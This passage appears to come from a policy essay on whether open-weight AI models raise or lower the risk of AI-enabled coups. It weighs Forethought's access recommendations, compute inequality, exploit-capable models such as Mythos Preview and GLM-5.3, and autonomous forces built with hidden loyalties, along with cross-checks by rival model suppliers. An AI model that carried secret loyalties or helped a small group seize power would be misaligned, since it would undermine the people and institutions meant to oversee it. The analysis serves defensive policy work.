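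An ungated copy is least useful to a president, who may already command the weapons, can appoint new approvers and can order officials to install a version of the model that does not require signatures. As Davidson points out, a head of state also acts openly and claims legal authority for each step, so secrecy matters less. The copy would help mainly in the early stages, when the official system might refuse a request and officials could leak the refusal. After that, the president needs people to carry out orders, and the copy does not make reluctant officers obey.

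Premise 5 therefore holds most clearly for the people least likely to succeed, and it has almost no bearing on the person a quorum most needs to restrain.

### One holder, none, several or everyone

Forethought would go further and say that free access can protect a country from coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that an ability that helps people seize power is most dangerous when only a small group has it. If a president and the opposition both have an excellent strategic adviser, each can anticipate the other's moves. If only the president has one, the opposition may not understand what is happening until it is too late to respond.

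They compare groups of holders by the risk of a coup and the risk of proliferation, meaning that terrorists or foreign enemies get the ability.

| Who has the ability | Coup risk | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|
| One person or a small group | Very high | Limited, unless it leaks |
| Nobody | Low, but very high if one insider gets past the safeguards | Limited |
| Several trusted and independent groups | Lower, because they can check each other | Limited if they all keep it secure |
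| The public | No exclusive access to exploit | High for dangerous abilities |

The second row is less safe than it looks. If a company trained its model to refuse all requests for help with cyberattacks, but its chief executive could remove that training, the company would have accidentally made the chief executive the single holder of that capability.

Forethought's recommendations also vary by ability. Strategic advice should normally be public, because Forethought thinks sharing it is unlikely to be catastrophic. Weapons design should stay restricted under government oversight, and cyber abilities should go to defenders first. The ability to do AI research should be available to a developer's staff and outside auditors, so that nobody can secretly build models loyal to one person. If trusted outsiders cannot have an ability, they should at least see the records of its use.

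This supports wide access to many abilities, but not necessarily open weights. A company can offer the public a strategic adviser through a monitored service that keeps the records Forethought wants. The advantage of open weights over such a service is that a government cannot order a company to cut off the opposition's copies. A serious disadvantage is that one file contains everything the model can do, so a developer cannot release the ability to give good strategic advice while reliably withholding the ability to write exploits.

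Others who worry about concentrated power disagree about how much openness the danger justifies. Chatham House calls concentration a fundamental risk that only wider access and democratic control can reduce. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work on the most advanced AI, but accepts that such systems could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. He wants a well-funded research commons, but not openness regardless of the risks. CSET lists less concentration of power as a benefit of open models and the developer's loss of control as a risk. All three are concerned mainly with the AI industry, but a competitive industry could still supply an army that one person commands.

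Whether publishing a model reduces the total risk of a coup depends on how many potential plotters it helps, and by how much. Suppose exclusive access would raise a president's chance of a successful coup over ten years by five percentage points, and publishing the model would cut this increase to one point but also help 100 discontented colonels. If it raised each colonel's chance by 0.02 points, the total increase would be three points, and publishing would be safer. Above 0.04 points per colonel, the total would exceed five, and exclusive access would be safer.

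Nobody has measured these quantities. The poor record of junior officers suggests that strategic advice would add little to each colonel's chance, which supports Forethought's view of such advice. An ability that works without other people's obedience, such as designing a weapon that a small group could build and use, could add far more.

Today's open-weight models also reduce exclusive access only partly, because they arrive months after the closed ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is about AI takeover and criminal misuse, treats a closed lead of about six months as protection, since the people with the better models can warn everyone else and prepare. This assumes those people are on the public's side. If one of them is planning a coup, the plotter has about six months to use a model better than any open one.

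### The same weights, different resources

Two sides can download the same model and still be very unequal, partly because one has more computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that only 30 countries had public cloud regions with GPUs, and that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. Those figures compare countries, but similar differences exist within a country, where a coup takes place. A ministry with a data centre might run a thousand agents while an opposition party with one server runs 16.

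Falling prices don't remove that advantage. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, so both the party and the ministry can do much more with the same money. Forethought accepts the point and recommends extra rules against misuse where many people can use a model but only a few have the computing power to get the best from it.

How much a shortage of computers matters depends on the task. Reading every citizen's messages takes a data centre, but checking whether a decree is lawful or writing a warning to soldiers takes one competent model and a few minutes. Much of what opponents need is this smaller kind of work, so they may be hurt less by a shortage of computers than by a lack of information that a model cannot supply, such as where the army's vehicles are going.

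Plotters also choose when to act, so they can prepare for one night, while their opponents have to stay alert for years without knowing who is plotting. A model can help the opponents watch for warning signs, but only if they have access to the relevant records and can tolerate many false alarms.

Abilities that favour attack are a further problem because giving them to both sides does not restore the balance. For example, if an attacker needs to break into any one of 20 organisations, and each has an independent 95% chance of repelling the attack, the attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defenders use the same model to raise each organisation's chance to 98%, the attacker's chance falls only to 33%. This is a good reason for Forethought's exception for cyber abilities, though open-weight releases such as GLM-5.3 have already made that exception partly moot.

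### Smaller coalitions after Mythos

After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, some people argued that such models reduce the number of people needed to threaten a government. Disrupting a state's computer systems during a political crisis used to require skilled hackers and time. With such a model, a smaller group with less training could do it faster, and the group would not need overwhelming force if it could disrupt the right systems at the right time.

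A smaller group is also more likely to keep its plot secret. If each member has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plot, a group of 20 has a 36% chance of staying secret, and a group of five has a 77% chance. This argument at first applied only to people with access to Mythos Preview. It extended to open weights when GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, came close to Mythos Preview's record at building exploits.

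The argument is convincing about disruption but much weaker about taking power, which requires people to obey afterwards. In Singh's account, a coup's outcome depends on the hundreds of officers outside the plot, who have to judge which side will win. A model that replaces 15 hackers does not reduce the number of these officers, and an anonymous group may find them harder to persuade because it has no well-known general to speak for it. Disruption could still affect the result by preventing loyal officers from finding out what their colleagues are doing, so an armed force should have more than one way to confirm orders.

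Attackers are also less likely to succeed when they need to control several systems at once. If they have a 50% chance with each of five independent systems, they will control all five about 3% of the time. Systems that share a flaw are not independent, so the real chance could be much higher. Forces that buy from several suppliers reduce that danger.

Restricting a model protects against outsiders, but it can give insiders an advantage. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, one company decided which institutions could protect themselves first. Anyone with authorised access could also have been part of a small coalition, and for a few months would have had an ability that most of the potential victims lacked. Releasing the model to more defenders helps protect against such insiders.

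### When fewer soldiers have to choose

The coups that Singh and De Bruin studied all involved human armies. Forethought is most worried about future armies in which autonomous machines replace most soldiers. A machine has no career to protect and no colleagues to watch, so the inequality for officers would not apply to it. It would support whichever side its designers and commanders had set it up to support.

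Davidson told Filan that a plotter might need the loyalty of only 10% of such a force if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. The opposition's free models would be little help by then, because they could give advice but could not be installed on government-controlled robots. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and called the number "very made up".

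The delay before free models catch up could also matter more if AI progress speeds up. At the rate AISI estimated for cyber work, closed models with a four-month lead can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as free models can. If AI research sped up so much that this task length doubled every month, the same lead would let closed models complete tasks 16 times as long. An opposition relying on free models might then be almost as badly off as one with no model at all.

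The checks Davidson suggests for this future resemble the rival forces in De Bruin's research. Two companies could train models separately and examine each other's models for hidden loyalties. One company's model could control a robot while the other's had the power to shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both. But a head of state who chose both suppliers and approved both sets of instructions might manage that, so someone else would have to control at least one of the models.
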